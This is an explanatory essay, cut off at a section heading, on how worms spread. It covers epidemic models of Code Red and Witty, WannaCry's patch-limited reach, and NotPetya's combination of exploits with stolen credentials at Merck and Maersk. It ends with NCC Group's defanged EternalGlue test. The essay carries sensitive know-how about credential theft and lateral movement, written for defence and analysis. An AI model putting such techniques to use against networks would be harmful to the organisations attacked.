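# Credential theft and lateral movement: how worms spread to patched machines, and whether AI agents would rely on it more

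## Why worms that use only exploits run out of machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. Most well-known worms got in through an exploit, which is a technique or program that uses a software flaw to gain access to a machine. Some worms, and many human intruders, also use credential theft, which means they take passwords and other proofs of identity from one machine and use them to log in to others. Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from one compromised machine to others in the same network or in connected systems.

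An exploit works only on machines that have a particular software flaw, and the software's maker can remove the flaw by issuing a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code. A stolen password works even after a machine is fully patched. The NotPetya worm of 2017 used both methods and did enormous damage. The author of a scripted worm chooses all its methods in advance, whereas an AI agent built on a language model can choose its next action based on what it observes, so it might make more use of any credentials it finds. To judge whether it would, we first need to know what stops a worm that has no credentials.

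### The epidemic equation

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) models the spread of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. In the model, N is the number of reachable machines that still have the flaw the worm exploits, or the unpatched pool, and I is the number of infected machines at time t. The rate b is the number of victims that one infected machine finds and compromises per hour at the start, when almost the whole pool is still uninfected.

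At first, then, I infected machines produce bI new infections per hour. Later, some of their attempts land on machines that already carry the worm, and those attempts achieve nothing. Once a fraction I/N of the pool has the worm, only the remaining share, 1 − I/N, of the hits produces a new infection. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which I grows:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists have long used for diseases in a closed population. While I is small compared with N, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = bI. That is exponential growth, with the number of infected machines doubling every 0.69/b hours. Growth is fastest when the worm has taken half the pool. After that the shortage of fresh targets outweighs the growing number of attackers, and when I reaches N the bracket is zero and the spread stops. Depletion is the name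 used here for that slowing and end. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the pool carries the worm.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of Code Red probes arriving each hour at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They obtained a b of about 1.8 per hour, or a doubling roughly every 23 minutes. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time, but the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours earlier, so the worm had already found most of the servers it was going to find.

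The model makes strong assumptions: N is fixed, b is the same for every machine, each copy of the worm picks its targets at random, infected machines stay infected, and there are no firewalls. Targets were not random in an early version of Code Red. A programming error made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so the worm spread slowly and never took many machines. But the ceiling at N does not depend on any of these assumptions, because N is the number of machines within reach that have the flaw, and the exploit works only on those. The assumptions affect how quickly the worm approaches the ceiling and how close it gets.

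### A network that is 97 percent patched

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and has patched 970 of them against a certain flaw, leaving an unpatched pool of 30. A worm that spreads only through that flaw starts on one of the 30, and b is 1 per hour.

| Hours since the start | Infected machines | Unpatched machines still uninfected | New infections per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29 | 1.0 |
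| 2 | 6 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 28 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |

(The equation gives fractions of machines, which are rounded here.) A worm ten times as fast would reach the same totals in under an hour, but it would also stop at 30 machines. To infect more, the worm's author would have to add a second exploit, which would work only on machines that lack the patch for it. The other machines are as close on the network and as valuable to the attacker as the 30, but the worm has no way into them.

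### Witty, a measured case of depletion

The Witty worm provided an unusually clean test in March 2004. It exploited a flaw in firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems, and began to spread the day after the flaw became public. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked it with a "network telescope", a large block of internet addresses with almost no real machines behind them. The block covers about 1/256 of all addresses, so it receives about one in every 256 packets that a worm sends to random addresses, and the researchers can count the machines sending them.

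The two researchers estimated that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to Witty. After the first minute the outbreak followed the S-curve, and after 45 minutes the number of active infected machines leveled off, which they took as a sign that almost all the vulnerable machines had been infected. The owners of these machines had all installed security software, but it didn't protect them from the worm. The small number of vulnerable machines capped the outbreak far below that of an earlier worm, SQL Slammer, which had infected between 75,000 and 100,000.

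The figures also allow a rough check on the equation. At the peak, the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second to addresses drawn from about 4.3 billion, of which some 12,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine therefore hit a vulnerable one about every six minutes, which gives a b of roughly 10 per hour. Starting from the 160 infected hosts the telescope had recorded after 30 seconds, the equation predicts that the worm would hold 95 percent of the pool at about the 45-minute mark. Some of this agreement is luck, since the sending rate varied a good deal over the outbreak, but a calculation with so few inputs could easily have been off by hours.

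Researchers disagree about how the worm reached those 160 hosts in half a minute, since no worm starting from one machine could have infected so many that quickly by random scanning. Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker had prepared a list of targets or already controlled some machines. Errata Security (2014) argued instead that the first victims were network monitors, which read the traffic for huge blocks of addresses and so were far more likely to receive an early copy. The answer affects the start of the infection curve but not the level it finally reaches.

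The claim that Witty took nearly everything needs a correction, because about a tenth of the machines with the flaw escaped. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reconstructed the state of the worm's random-number generator from the packets it sent, and found that an error in how the worm built its target addresses kept it from ever producing about 10 percent of them. Witty therefore exhausted only the machines it could reach, which is why the definition of the pool includes the word "reachable". The number of infected machines may also have been higher than the 12,451 addresses the telescope recorded in 75 minutes. In *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought 12,000 was on the low side, because some machines crashed before the telescope could see them and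 others sat behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing traffic.

Depletion only partly explains Witty's decline. Half of the infected hosts had gone quiet within 12 hours, mainly because the worm overwrote random parts of their disks until they crashed. The pool of vulnerable machines also grew slightly. Shannon and Moore saw hundreds more come online on Saturday morning, presumably as people switched them on, and the worm infected these too. The same thing happened on Sunday and Monday, with fewer uninfected machines left each time.

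### WannaCry and the effect of patching

Witty's victims had a day to install the fix, while WannaCry's had about eight weeks. WannaCry combined ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment, with a worm that scanned the local network and random internet addresses. It broke out on May 12, 2017, and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft (2017) reported that the exploit worked only against unpatched machines running Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or earlier systems, and that it had released the patch on March 14.

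Every infected health organization in England had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have patched them at any time since March. According to the same report, proper management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected organizations whether they had patched or not. A firewall leaves the flaw in place but makes the machine unreachable, so it also reduces the number of machines a worm can infect.

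WannaCry was stopped before it could run out of vulnerable machines. Each new copy first tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer, and on the evening of May 12 a security researcher activated this "kill switch". During the outbreak Microsoft also gave all customers a patch for old systems such as Windows XP, which normally only those with special support contracts would have received. Its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called this a "highly unusual step". A month later Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted 91,081 machines on the open internet that still had the flaw (*Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*). Kopriva's *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (2022) found 5,565 in Shodan's data, some of them probably decoys set up by researchers. The number of vulnerable machines visible from the internet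 had therefore fallen by about 94 percent in five years. Neither count covers machines inside company networks.

The share of vulnerable machines inside those networks varied. Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* reported results from a free scanning tool in July 2017. The administrator of one network of 10,000 machines found only two vulnerable to EternalBlue, so a worm relying on that exploit alone could have infected only those two. But across all the scans, about one host in nine was vulnerable.

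Patching also slows a worm that scans at random, since b depends on N. When fewer machines are vulnerable, each copy has to try more addresses before it hits one. When Code Red became active again on August 1, 2001, with the same code as before, Staniford and colleagues found that b had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. They inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40 percent of what it was in July.

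All of this applies to worms that can get in only through a flaw, but even in 2001 some worms had other ways in. Nimda, which appeared that September, is thought to have used at least five methods of spreading, including bulk email and copying itself into shared folders that anyone on the network could write to. Credentials are a more general way around the limit.

### Credentials and sessions

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. According to Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*, a Windows credential combines an identity, typically a user name, with a secret that proves it. The best-known secret is a password. Computers usually store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. The hash is a fixed-length string computed by a one-way function, which can't simply be run backward, and the same password always gives the same hash.

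Hashing gives Windows passwords limited protection, because one of the login methods Windows supports works from the hash. An intruder who has copied the hash can log in without learning the password, and the hash stays valid until the user changes the password. This technique is called "pass the hash". Microsoft's *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash Attacks and Other Credential Theft* groups it with other attacks in which the intruder captures credentials on one compromised computer and uses them to log in to others. Ten years after the first version of that paper, Microsoft still considered the techniques relevant.

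Other credentials work in a similar way. A ticket is a time-limited piece of data that a central login server issues to a user. The user's machine presents it to file servers and other services in place of a password. A key is a long secret number, often stored in a file, that a person or program uses to prove its identity to a remote server. An access token is a string that an online service issues so that a program can act on someone's behalf, for example to publish a new version of some software. In most cases, anyone who copies a ticket, key or token can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

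Machines keep credentials where an intruder can find them so that people who have logged in can open shared folders and read their mail without typing the password again for every server. Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication* describes how a Windows process keeps users' credentials in memory as hashes, as tickets, or as passwords that the system has encrypted but can decrypt. These credentials belong to active sessions, which are logins that nobody has closed. Remote logins create sessions, and so do scheduled tasks and background services that run under a user's account, even when nobody is at the keyboard. Smart cards do not solve the problem, because Windows still holds a hash for the account in memory.

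The encryption does not help much once an intruder has full control of the machine. Microsoft acknowledges that someone with system-level access can extract the secrets the same way the operating system does. Newer versions of Windows can isolate some of them, but Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works* lists exceptions, including passwords that a user types for an older login protocol. However, some secrets on a disk are not useful to a thief. For example, Windows stores data that lets a laptop check its owner's password away from the office, but no other computer will accept that data as a login.

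What an intruder can do with a stolen credential depends on the account. An ordinary account may open only its owner's files. An administrator account can install software, change settings and read memory that holds other users' credentials. Some administrator accounts are local to one machine, while a domain administrator controls a whole Windows network, or domain. A server called a domain controller checks logins for the domain. An ordinary domain controller also holds the credentials of every account in the domain, mostly as hashes, and an intruder who gains full control of it can impersonate any user in the domain.

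Powerful credentials are often present on less protected machines too. Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) warns that a machine's memory can hold a domain administrator's credentials as well as the current user's. This can happen, for example, when an administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to fix a fault and leaves the session open. Companies that set up machines automatically may also give each one the same local administrator name and password. Microsoft's *Credential Theft and How to Secure Credentials* points out that an attacker can then use the credential from one machine to move to the others.

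### Why a patched machine accepts an intruder's login

When a machine receives a login request, it checks the proof against its own record if the account is local, or asks the domain controller if it is a domain account. If the proof matches, the machine looks up what the account may do. An administrator may run programs on it remotely, as IT staff do every day with legitimate administration tools. None of these steps checks how the sender got the credential.

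A patch cannot stop a worm from logging in with stolen credentials, because there is no faulty code to correct. A machine that refused valid administrator logins would also lock out the IT department. Defenders have to change which credentials exist and where they are stored. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attack techniques, recommends limiting the overlap of credentials between systems, so that a stolen login works on fewer machines.

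In the network of 1,000 machines, suppose a technician has an administrator account that works on all of them and has an open session on one of the 30 unpatched machines. A worm that can steal credentials enters that machine through the flaw, copies the technician's login and can then enter the 970 patched machines. If the technician's only session is on a patched machine, and the 30 unpatched machines have no useful credentials in memory, the worm stops at 30. One such session on an unpatched machine is enough for the worm to spread further. If sessions are open on 50 machines picked at random, the probability that at least one of those machines is unpatched is about 79 percent.

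Patching more machines lowers that probability, so it remains worthwhile against a worm of this kind, but the number of unpatched machines no longer limits how many the worm can enter. The limit is now reach, the number of machines an intruder can enter by following credentials from one machine to the next. If the technician's account works on only 200 machines, the worm can enter those 200 and must then look for other people's sessions on them to go further. Depending on who has logged in where, its reach may be a handful of machines or the entire network.

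## NotPetya, 2017: an exploit combined with stolen credentials

NotPetya broke out on June 27, 2017, six weeks after WannaCry pushed companies to install the patch they had put off. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but paying would probably not have helped. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported no link between the encryption key and the ID each victim was told to send, so the attackers had no apparent way to work out a victim's key. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian military, and MITRE ATT&CK's *NotPetya* (2019) names the group as Sandworm Team. The name NotPetya distinguishes the malware from Petya, an older ransomware program it resembles, though Microsoft and others often call both Petya.

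### Entry through a tax program

Companies in Ukraine use the accounting software M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. By April 14, 2017, the attackers had broken into its maker's systems and begun adding a backdoor, a hidden means of remote control, to its updates. The drug company Merck described what followed in an internal report. The report appears in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruling on whether Merck's insurers had to pay for the damage. A server in Merck's Ukrainian office regularly checked for new versions of M.E.Doc and downloaded the altered ones. The attackers could then send the server instructions that looked like routine update traffic.

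On June 27 they used this kind of access to start NotPetya. At about 10:30 GMT, Microsoft saw M.E.Doc's updater launch the malware on a few machines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on the shipping company Maersk, gives a slightly different account. It reports that a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected update on June 22 and that the malware lay dormant for five days. The two accounts are consistent if the update carried only the backdoor and NotPetya arrived later.

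NotPetya reached the first machine in each company through an update from a supplier the company trusted, so it needed neither a missing patch nor a stolen password to get in. Security advice normally recommends installing such updates.

Through M.E.Doc, the attackers got into perhaps one server per company, and NotPetya had to spread from there on its own. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* divides the spread to each new machine into three phases. A copy of the worm chose a target, gained the privileges needed to control it, and ran the malware on it.

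### Choosing targets

Code Red and Witty tried random internet addresses, and most attempts failed, whereas NotPetya looked for machines nearby. On an ordinary workstation, it scanned the surrounding block of the local network. On a server, especially a domain controller, it also retrieved a list of the company's networks and machines from the service that assigns their network addresses. Microsoft calls this a unique "innovation" that sped up the worm. A copy that reached the right server could get a list of targets across the whole company and waste few attempts on empty addresses.

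The same choice kept NotPetya from spreading to unrelated organizations. *Live Incident Blog* (Lewis, 2017), which the security company NCC Group published during the outbreak, reported that the malware contacted only internal machines. Lewis expected it to spread quickly inside an organization but doubted that it would get out.

### Gaining privileges

NotPetya carried the EternalRomance exploit as well as EternalBlue, which WannaCry had used. Microsoft's March patch fixed the flaws behind both, so neither exploit could get the worm into machines that companies had patched after WannaCry.

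The worm also spread by impersonating accounts that already had access. It could act as the account it was running under, and it carried a modified version of Mimikatz, an open-source tool that extracts credentials from the memory of a Windows machine. According to Microsoft, the worm impersonated whichever accounts were logged in, including those of administrators, ordinary users, background services and the machine itself.

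These accounts were exposed because they had active sessions, so Windows was holding their credentials in memory. The worm could steal a company-wide administrator's credentials only if that administrator had a session on a machine it had infected. According to Microsoft, NotPetya also did not take the credentials of every user from the domain controllers it entered, although a human intruder with that much control could have done so.

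The one exception was the passwords that some users let Windows save for remote desktop connections, which stay available after the remote session has ended. Both Microsoft's first analysis and the *Malware Initial Findings Report* (2017) from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, found that the worm searched for these saved passwords.

Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, ran NotPetya in a laboratory and watched its network traffic. Besides the account it was running under, the worm seemed to try only the last account it had extracted from memory. If five administrators had sessions on a machine, a copy that behaved this way would have used only one of their accounts, even if another gave access to many more machines. The worm's author had fixed this rule in advance, and a copy could not judge which account was more useful.

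One stolen account could be enough for NotPetya to spread. According to Idaho National Laboratory's reconstruction, a Maersk administrator logged in to the infected Ukrainian server on June 26, the day before the outbreak, and NotPetya harvested the credentials. If the malware started only on the 27th, the administrator's session was probably still open then.

Accounts used by software can be riskier than those used by people, because a background service may stay logged in day and night. An insider quoted by the Polish security site Sekurak said that before the attack, staff often made service accounts on Maersk's network local administrators "to make things work", and that several applications would share one such account. An attacker who stole a credential from one application's server could then use it to get into the servers of the others.

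### Running the program remotely

Once the worm had a suitable account, it copied itself to the target through ordinary Windows file sharing. It then ran the copy with an administration tool, either PsExec, which it carried with it, or Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), which is part of Windows. Patching the target didn't prevent this because the login was valid.

### How the two routes fed each other

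Reading other users' credentials from a machine's memory requires high privileges on that machine. A copy of the worm running under an ordinary employee's account could not do this, and that account might not give it access to any other machine. The exploits gave the worm full control of an unpatched machine, no matter who was logged in, so it could collect any credentials in memory. With an administrator's credentials, it could enter patched machines, where it again had enough control to collect more.

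Stolen credentials also helped the exploit by taking the worm into parts of a network that it could not have reached before, where some machines still lacked the patch. An exploit doesn't need an account, so it can work on a machine outside any Windows domain, where a stolen account may be useless. MITRE ATT&CK notes that NotPetya used an exploit to cross from office networks into industrial ones.

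In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 machines are unpatched. Suppose NotPetya starts on a patched accounting server, where the only account it can use is an ordinary one that has no access to other machines. It can't spread using credentials alone, and using exploits alone it can infect only the 30 unpatched machines, for a total of 31. But if a technician whose account works on every machine is logged in to one of those 30, NotPetya can use an exploit to reach that machine, steal the technician's credentials, and use them to infect the rest of the 1,000.

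### How much of the spread came from credentials

In its overview, Microsoft attributes most of the spread in the attacks it investigated to impersonation. CISA also describes credential theft as the most effective method "in most cases". Neither published the number of machines infected by each route.

Laboratory work confirms that NotPetya could try to spread using stolen credentials. US-CERT found the code for this but did not see the worm spread that way in its own tests. Gofman did see the worm use extracted credentials to try to log in to other machines. It is uncertain how often this happened in real companies.

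Microsoft's sample may not be typical. It came from cases Microsoft was asked to investigate, and Microsoft does not say how many there were or how it chose them. Its automatic reporting was also incomplete. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports Microsoft's figure of fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, but Merck alone had more than 40,000. Microsoft therefore missed at least half of the infections, and those could have followed a different pattern.

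Stolen credentials also mattered more because of the timing, as Microsoft itself points out. Companies had just rushed to patch because of WannaCry, so the exploits worked on fewer machines. If the same code had been released in April, before WannaCry, the exploits would presumably have accounted for a larger share of the spread. Microsoft's finding therefore describes networks as they were in late June 2017.

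The order in which the worm tried its methods is a further difficulty, because many machines were open to both exploits and stolen credentials. If it tried credentials first, an unpatched machine entered with a stolen login would count as a credential infection even though an exploit would also have worked. Gofman found that the worm turned to the exploits when everything else had failed, but the same post describes the steps as running at the same time. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017), from the first days of the outbreak, put the exploits first and credentials second. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the worm skipped the exploits where it detected certain antivirus products. Gofman's order and this omission would both raise the share of infections by credentials, so a high share would not show that credentials were the only way into those machines.

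Microsoft's strongest evidence comes from an organization that had installed the patch on 97 percent of its endpoints (users' computers and similar devices) but still had an "enterprise-wide" NotPetya infection. The exploits could have infected at most the remaining 3 percent, so the worm must have reached the other machines using credentials, the only other method in its code. This conclusion doesn't depend on which method the worm tried first or on the exact number of infected machines. Even if "enterprise-wide" meant only half of the endpoints, that would be far more than 3 percent.

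But Microsoft does not name the organization or give its size. The 97 percent may leave out machines the IT department had lost track of, which are also the least likely to be patched. A single case, which Microsoft picked to make a point, can show that heavy patching was not enough to contain NotPetya, but not how often it failed. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* repeats a report of an attacked Windows 10 machine that had all of June's patches and no longer ran the vulnerable file-sharing protocol. This account is second-hand, but it fits the same explanation.

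Measuring how much each route contributed to the spread requires a record of how each machine was infected. NCC Group later kept such a record for a harmless rebuilt version of the worm.

### Merck and Maersk

The best public figures on NotPetya's speed come from the Merck ruling. NotPetya spread to about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds of the first infection, about 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in total. Production sites went offline, and MITRE ATT&CK records that the company could not meet demand for certain vaccines.

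The worm went from one machine to 10,000 in 90 seconds, doubling about every seven seconds. The next doubling took three and a half minutes. The epidemic equation, fitted to the first 90 seconds and a final total of 40,000, predicts that the worm would infect 95 percent of that total in little more than two minutes. After five minutes it had infected only about half. Merck's network did not behave as if every machine were equally easy to reach. The worm seems to have infected one large part of the network almost at once and taken much longer to infect the rest.

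Several explanations are possible. One powerful account may have opened the first 10,000 machines, after which the worm had to find others. Some sites may have had slow connections, or many computers still switched off, since it was early morning at Merck's headquarters in New Jersey. The figures are rounded, but they show how fast the combination worked. The ruling does not separate machines entered with credentials from those entered with an exploit, so the figures aren't evidence that credentials accounted for most of the spread.

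Maersk's figures have the same gap. According to Idaho National Laboratory, NotPetya spread through the company's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with cranes or entry gates. Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, and took 13 days to restore its global applications. Its former technology chief, Adam Banks, put the cost at $350 million in 2019. By the time of Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, his figure was $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

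### Where to block the worm

Many defenders concluded that they should disable the tools NotPetya used to start itself on other machines. CISA advised organizations to block remote execution through PsExec and to disable or limit remote WMI. In its overview, Microsoft argues against relying on this and calls the idea a popular misconception.

Microsoft argues that an intruder with valid administrator credentials can easily switch to another tool, because Windows offers several ways to run a program on a remote machine. A company can't close all of them, since its IT staff need at least one to do their work, and the intruder can use whichever one remains. Microsoft therefore tells defenders to concentrate on the second phase, where the intruder gains privileges.

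| Phase | Possible defense | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Separate networks; firewalls that stop workstations from contacting one another | Machines that have to communicate for work |
| Gaining privileges with an exploit | The March 2017 patch | Every machine that a stolen credential opens |
| Gaining privileges with credentials | Fewer administrator accounts, with sessions on fewer machines | Unpatched machines |
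| Running the program | Blocking PsExec and WMI | Any other remote administration tool |

Against NotPetya, CISA's advice would have worked better than Microsoft's argument implies. The worm's credential route used only two tools, and a scripted worm cannot look for a third, so blocking both would have stopped that route. Idaho National Laboratory reaches the same conclusion in its step-by-step analysis, which shows that cutting off remote execution disables two of the worm's four methods and leaves the two exploits. Microsoft's first analysis had also suggested turning off remote WMI and file sharing, but only very briefly, while companies assessed the damage.

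The disagreement is mostly about which attacker to defend against. Microsoft was also writing about targeted data theft, in which human intruders use the same techniques and can switch tools when one fails. Blocking two tools delays these intruders a little. Exposing fewer credentials hinders them whichever tool they try next, and it would also have limited NotPetya. A second version of NotPetya could have used a third tool to get around the block.

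Defenses in the second phase can disrupt normal work, a drawback that Microsoft's overview says little about. Administrators need to log in somewhere, and removing rights that staff granted "to make things work" can break the applications that depend on them. The insider whom Sekurak quotes describes pushing for controls on privileged accounts for two years, with limited funding and no one clearly in charge of security. Banks, speaking about Maersk, also told Computer Weekly that managing privileged access is extremely important.

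Protecting credentials without installing the patch would not have been enough either, because the exploits needed no credentials. Microsoft concluded from the 97 percent case that closing only one of the two routes is not enough.

### What ended the spread inside a company

Banks told Computer Weekly that the worm had infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers at Maersk within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". His numbers are rough, since Maersk had only 6,200 servers according to the same article. If he is right about the main point, the outbreak at Maersk ended because NotPetya had infected every machine it could enter with either the exploit or stolen credentials, which was nearly the whole Windows network. WannaCry would have run out of targets once it had infected the unpatched machines.

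Luck partly determined which machines NotPetya missed. On the podcast The Ransomware Files, former staff of Maersk's identity team recall how the company rescued its only surviving copy of Active Directory, the database of accounts that domain controllers hold. Banks credits a power cut in Lagos with shortening the recovery by up to four weeks. The power cut probably explains why that copy survived, because a worm can't infect a machine that has no power.

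NotPetya also disabled the machines it was spreading from. Each copy scheduled a restart, after which the machine no longer loaded Windows and could not attack others. Microsoft found a random delay of 10 to 60 minutes before the restart, while US-CERT measured exactly one hour. Each copy could therefore spread for an hour at most, a limit that the Code Red model does not include.

The timer probably did little to save the largest victims. Maersk's network fell in seven minutes, less than the shortest delay Microsoft observed, and Merck had lost 20,000 machines before any timer could have run out. The timer mainly limited later infections. A NotPetya copy that found no new victim within the hour left nothing behind that could infect a laptop brought back to the office the next day or wait for an administrator to log in. Witty's surviving copies, by contrast, could still infect machines that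 people switched on over the weekend and on Monday. Each new NotPetya infection started a new timer, however, so the worm could last longer in a network where it kept finding machines over time.

The destruction also made stolen credentials less useful for spreading. At Maersk, it badly damaged Active Directory and the address service, according to Computer Weekly. With the domain controllers down, stolen domain credentials would have stopped working on much of the network. Microsoft describes companies where legitimate users were locked out too. Their online email was still running, but staff could not log in because the servers that checked their passwords were down.

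### What carried it between companies

NotPetya tried only internal addresses and stopped running within about an hour, but it still reached at least 64 countries. It spread between countries mostly inside companies, because a multinational's Ukrainian office was usually on the same network as its headquarters, and administrators' accounts often worked in both places.

M.E.Doc brought the worm to each of these companies separately. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, Maersk's security chief, Andrew Powell, estimates that NotPetya damaged about 600 companies, and says the number was that high because Ukraine in effect required firms doing business there to use the program. The attackers could reach only M.E.Doc's customers this way, and how many machines each customer lost depended on its own network. The Merck ruling lists Rosneft, Russia's largest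 oil producer, among the victims, so if the US attribution to Russia is right, the attackers either did not foresee how far the worm would spread or did not care.

NotPetya may have reached some victims through a business partner's network. CISA warned that organizations that shared a network with an infected organization were at risk, even if they didn't use M.E.Doc. If two companies' networks are permanently linked, a worm in one can find the other's machines among its internal addresses. The number of victims infected this way is unknown. Lewis also saw some evidence of infected emails on the first day, but CISA later identified M.E.Doc as the delivery mechanism.

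Across such a link, an exploit would have worked on any unpatched machine. A stolen Windows login is normally valid only in the company that issued it, because another company's domain controllers have no record of the account. It would have opened the partner's machines only if the two companies had set up their domains to trust each other's logins, or if someone, such as an outside IT contractor, used the same password in both.

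## A rebuilt NotPetya tested in working company networks

At the end of June 2017, days after the NotPetya outbreak, a company asked NCC Group for a version of the worm that it could safely run on its own network. The company thought its defenses would have stopped NotPetya, but admitted that "these are assumptions" (Whitehouse, 2017, *EternalGlue part one*). It also wanted a report on how the worm got from each machine to the next and how long that took, a record that is missing for Merck and Maersk. *Running the risk* (NCC Group, 2020) identified the company as Trafigura, a commodities trading firm.

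### How the copy differed from the original

NCC Group's engineers reverse-engineered NotPetya and rewrote it as EternalGlue. They kept its target selection, exploits and use of stolen credentials, but left out the code that destroyed data. The copy attacked only addresses on an approved list and reported each step to a central server. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a copy that lost contact with the server stopped, and the operators also had a kill switch. Trafigura excluded key systems at its mines and fuel terminals from the test, and its own staff ran the program.

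EternalGlue's speed does not directly measure NotPetya's. Trafigura's security chief, Mark Swift, says in The Innovator's *How Trafigura Put Its Cybersecurity To The Test* that the team found and corrected mistakes in how NotPetya scanned networks and stole logins. These corrections made the copy stronger than the original, but the team also limited how fast it could spread, to avoid overloading the network.

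The exploits could be unreliable even on vulnerable machines. Whitehouse wrote that, in NCC Group's experience, attempts to exploit the flaw EternalBlue targets succeeded as little as ten percent of the time. A valid administrator login normally works on the first try, so a worm that has one may do better to use it even against an unpatched machine.

### The first live test

The first live test took place on a part of Trafigura's engineering network that had no connection to its corporate systems, according to Brough's NCC Group article *EternalGlue revisited*. The worm started on one machine with low privileges, found three unpatched machines and gained full control of them. Within ten minutes it had spread through the department's network using stolen credentials, and two minutes later it infected the domain controller. When Trafigura used the kill switch after 45 minutes, the worm had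 infected all 107 hosts.

The starting machine and the three unpatched ones account for four of the 107, so the worm seems to have entered the other 103, or 96 percent, with credentials. A worm with the same exploits but no credentials would have stopped at four machines if all the others were patched. Brough does not say whether they were, and the exploits might eventually have opened any that were not.

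Three machines out of 107 is just under 3 percent, about the same as the unpatched share in the organization that Microsoft described as 97 percent patched. The outcome was also the same, but in this test the size of the network and the worm's starting point are known.

### The corporate network

Trafigura released the worm on its corporate network on November 8, 2018. Nothing happened for half an hour. Then the worm exploited an unpatched computer in Switzerland and gained privileges there. The team expected it to spread rapidly from that computer, but it did not, because of a security setting whose effect Trafigura had not fully understood.

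BornCity's *Harden Windows networks with AD option against NotPetya* identifies the setting as "Account is sensitive and cannot be delegated". Trafigura had applied it to its domain administrator accounts. Delegation lets a trusted program on one computer act for a user on another, for example when a web application fetches that user's files from a server. Microsoft's *Security Focus* explains that an intruder who controls such a computer could act as any user who has logged in to the program. The setting prevents this for the accounts that have it.

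Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers found log messages about the setting and concluded that the worm would have spread without the setting. BornCity claims only that the setting helps against the impersonation of domain administrators' sessions, so it may not stop other ways of stealing those accounts' credentials.

The team then made the test easier for the worm by infecting other starting machines, increasing the exposure each time, until a misconfiguration in a software development network allowed the worm to spread. By Brough's account, it compromised over 200 hosts in 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine gives 30 minutes and attributes the spread to a mistake in Active Directory. *EternalGlue* (Adams, Halbronn and Fisher, 2019), a conference talk by two of the engineers and a speaker for the client, reported that the production test also revealed exposed areas the client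 had not expected.

According to The Innovator's account, the team restarted the worm elsewhere after it reached the Swiss computer and before it took the 200 hosts. The exploit on the Swiss computer therefore led to little or no further spread. Brough's shorter account reads as if the worm went from that computer to the 200 hosts on its own. Neither account says whether the worm needed an exploit in the run that took the 200 hosts.

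### Runs that failed

In other runs the worm did not spread at all. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it got nowhere from the accounts of standard users without local administrator rights. Like the original, it had nothing to spread with from such an account. With what the researchers called "God rights", the worm would "100% propagate". (The client's antivirus software also stopped some early runs, which has no bearing on the role of credentials.)

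The researchers also said that the worm began moving laterally only after it had used EternalBlue, and that in a patched environment it would "not get through anything". This fits the runs that began with an ordinary account, in which the worm first had to exploit an unpatched machine and then find useful credentials on it. It cannot be true of every starting account, because a copy that begins with an administrator's rights does not need an exploit.

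The tests suggest that the worm used the exploit to get its first foothold and relied on credentials for nearly all of its spread. The first live test is the main evidence, since the larger corporate run may not have involved an exploit. Both took place at one company, Trafigura, there were few runs, and most of the figures come from NCC Group, which hoped to sell the service to others. Trafigura was probably not typical. Swift said it could take the risk because it knew how many machines it had and where its network ended, whereas Whitehouse thought most organizations had a wrong picture of their own network.

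Results from other companies would help, but reports conflict on whether any other company ran the test. Whitehouse told Infosecurity Magazine in 2019 that "a number of other customers" had run it too. The Innovator reported around January 2020 that no other company had, because those interested could not get internal approval.

### The exploit route on 50 virtual machines

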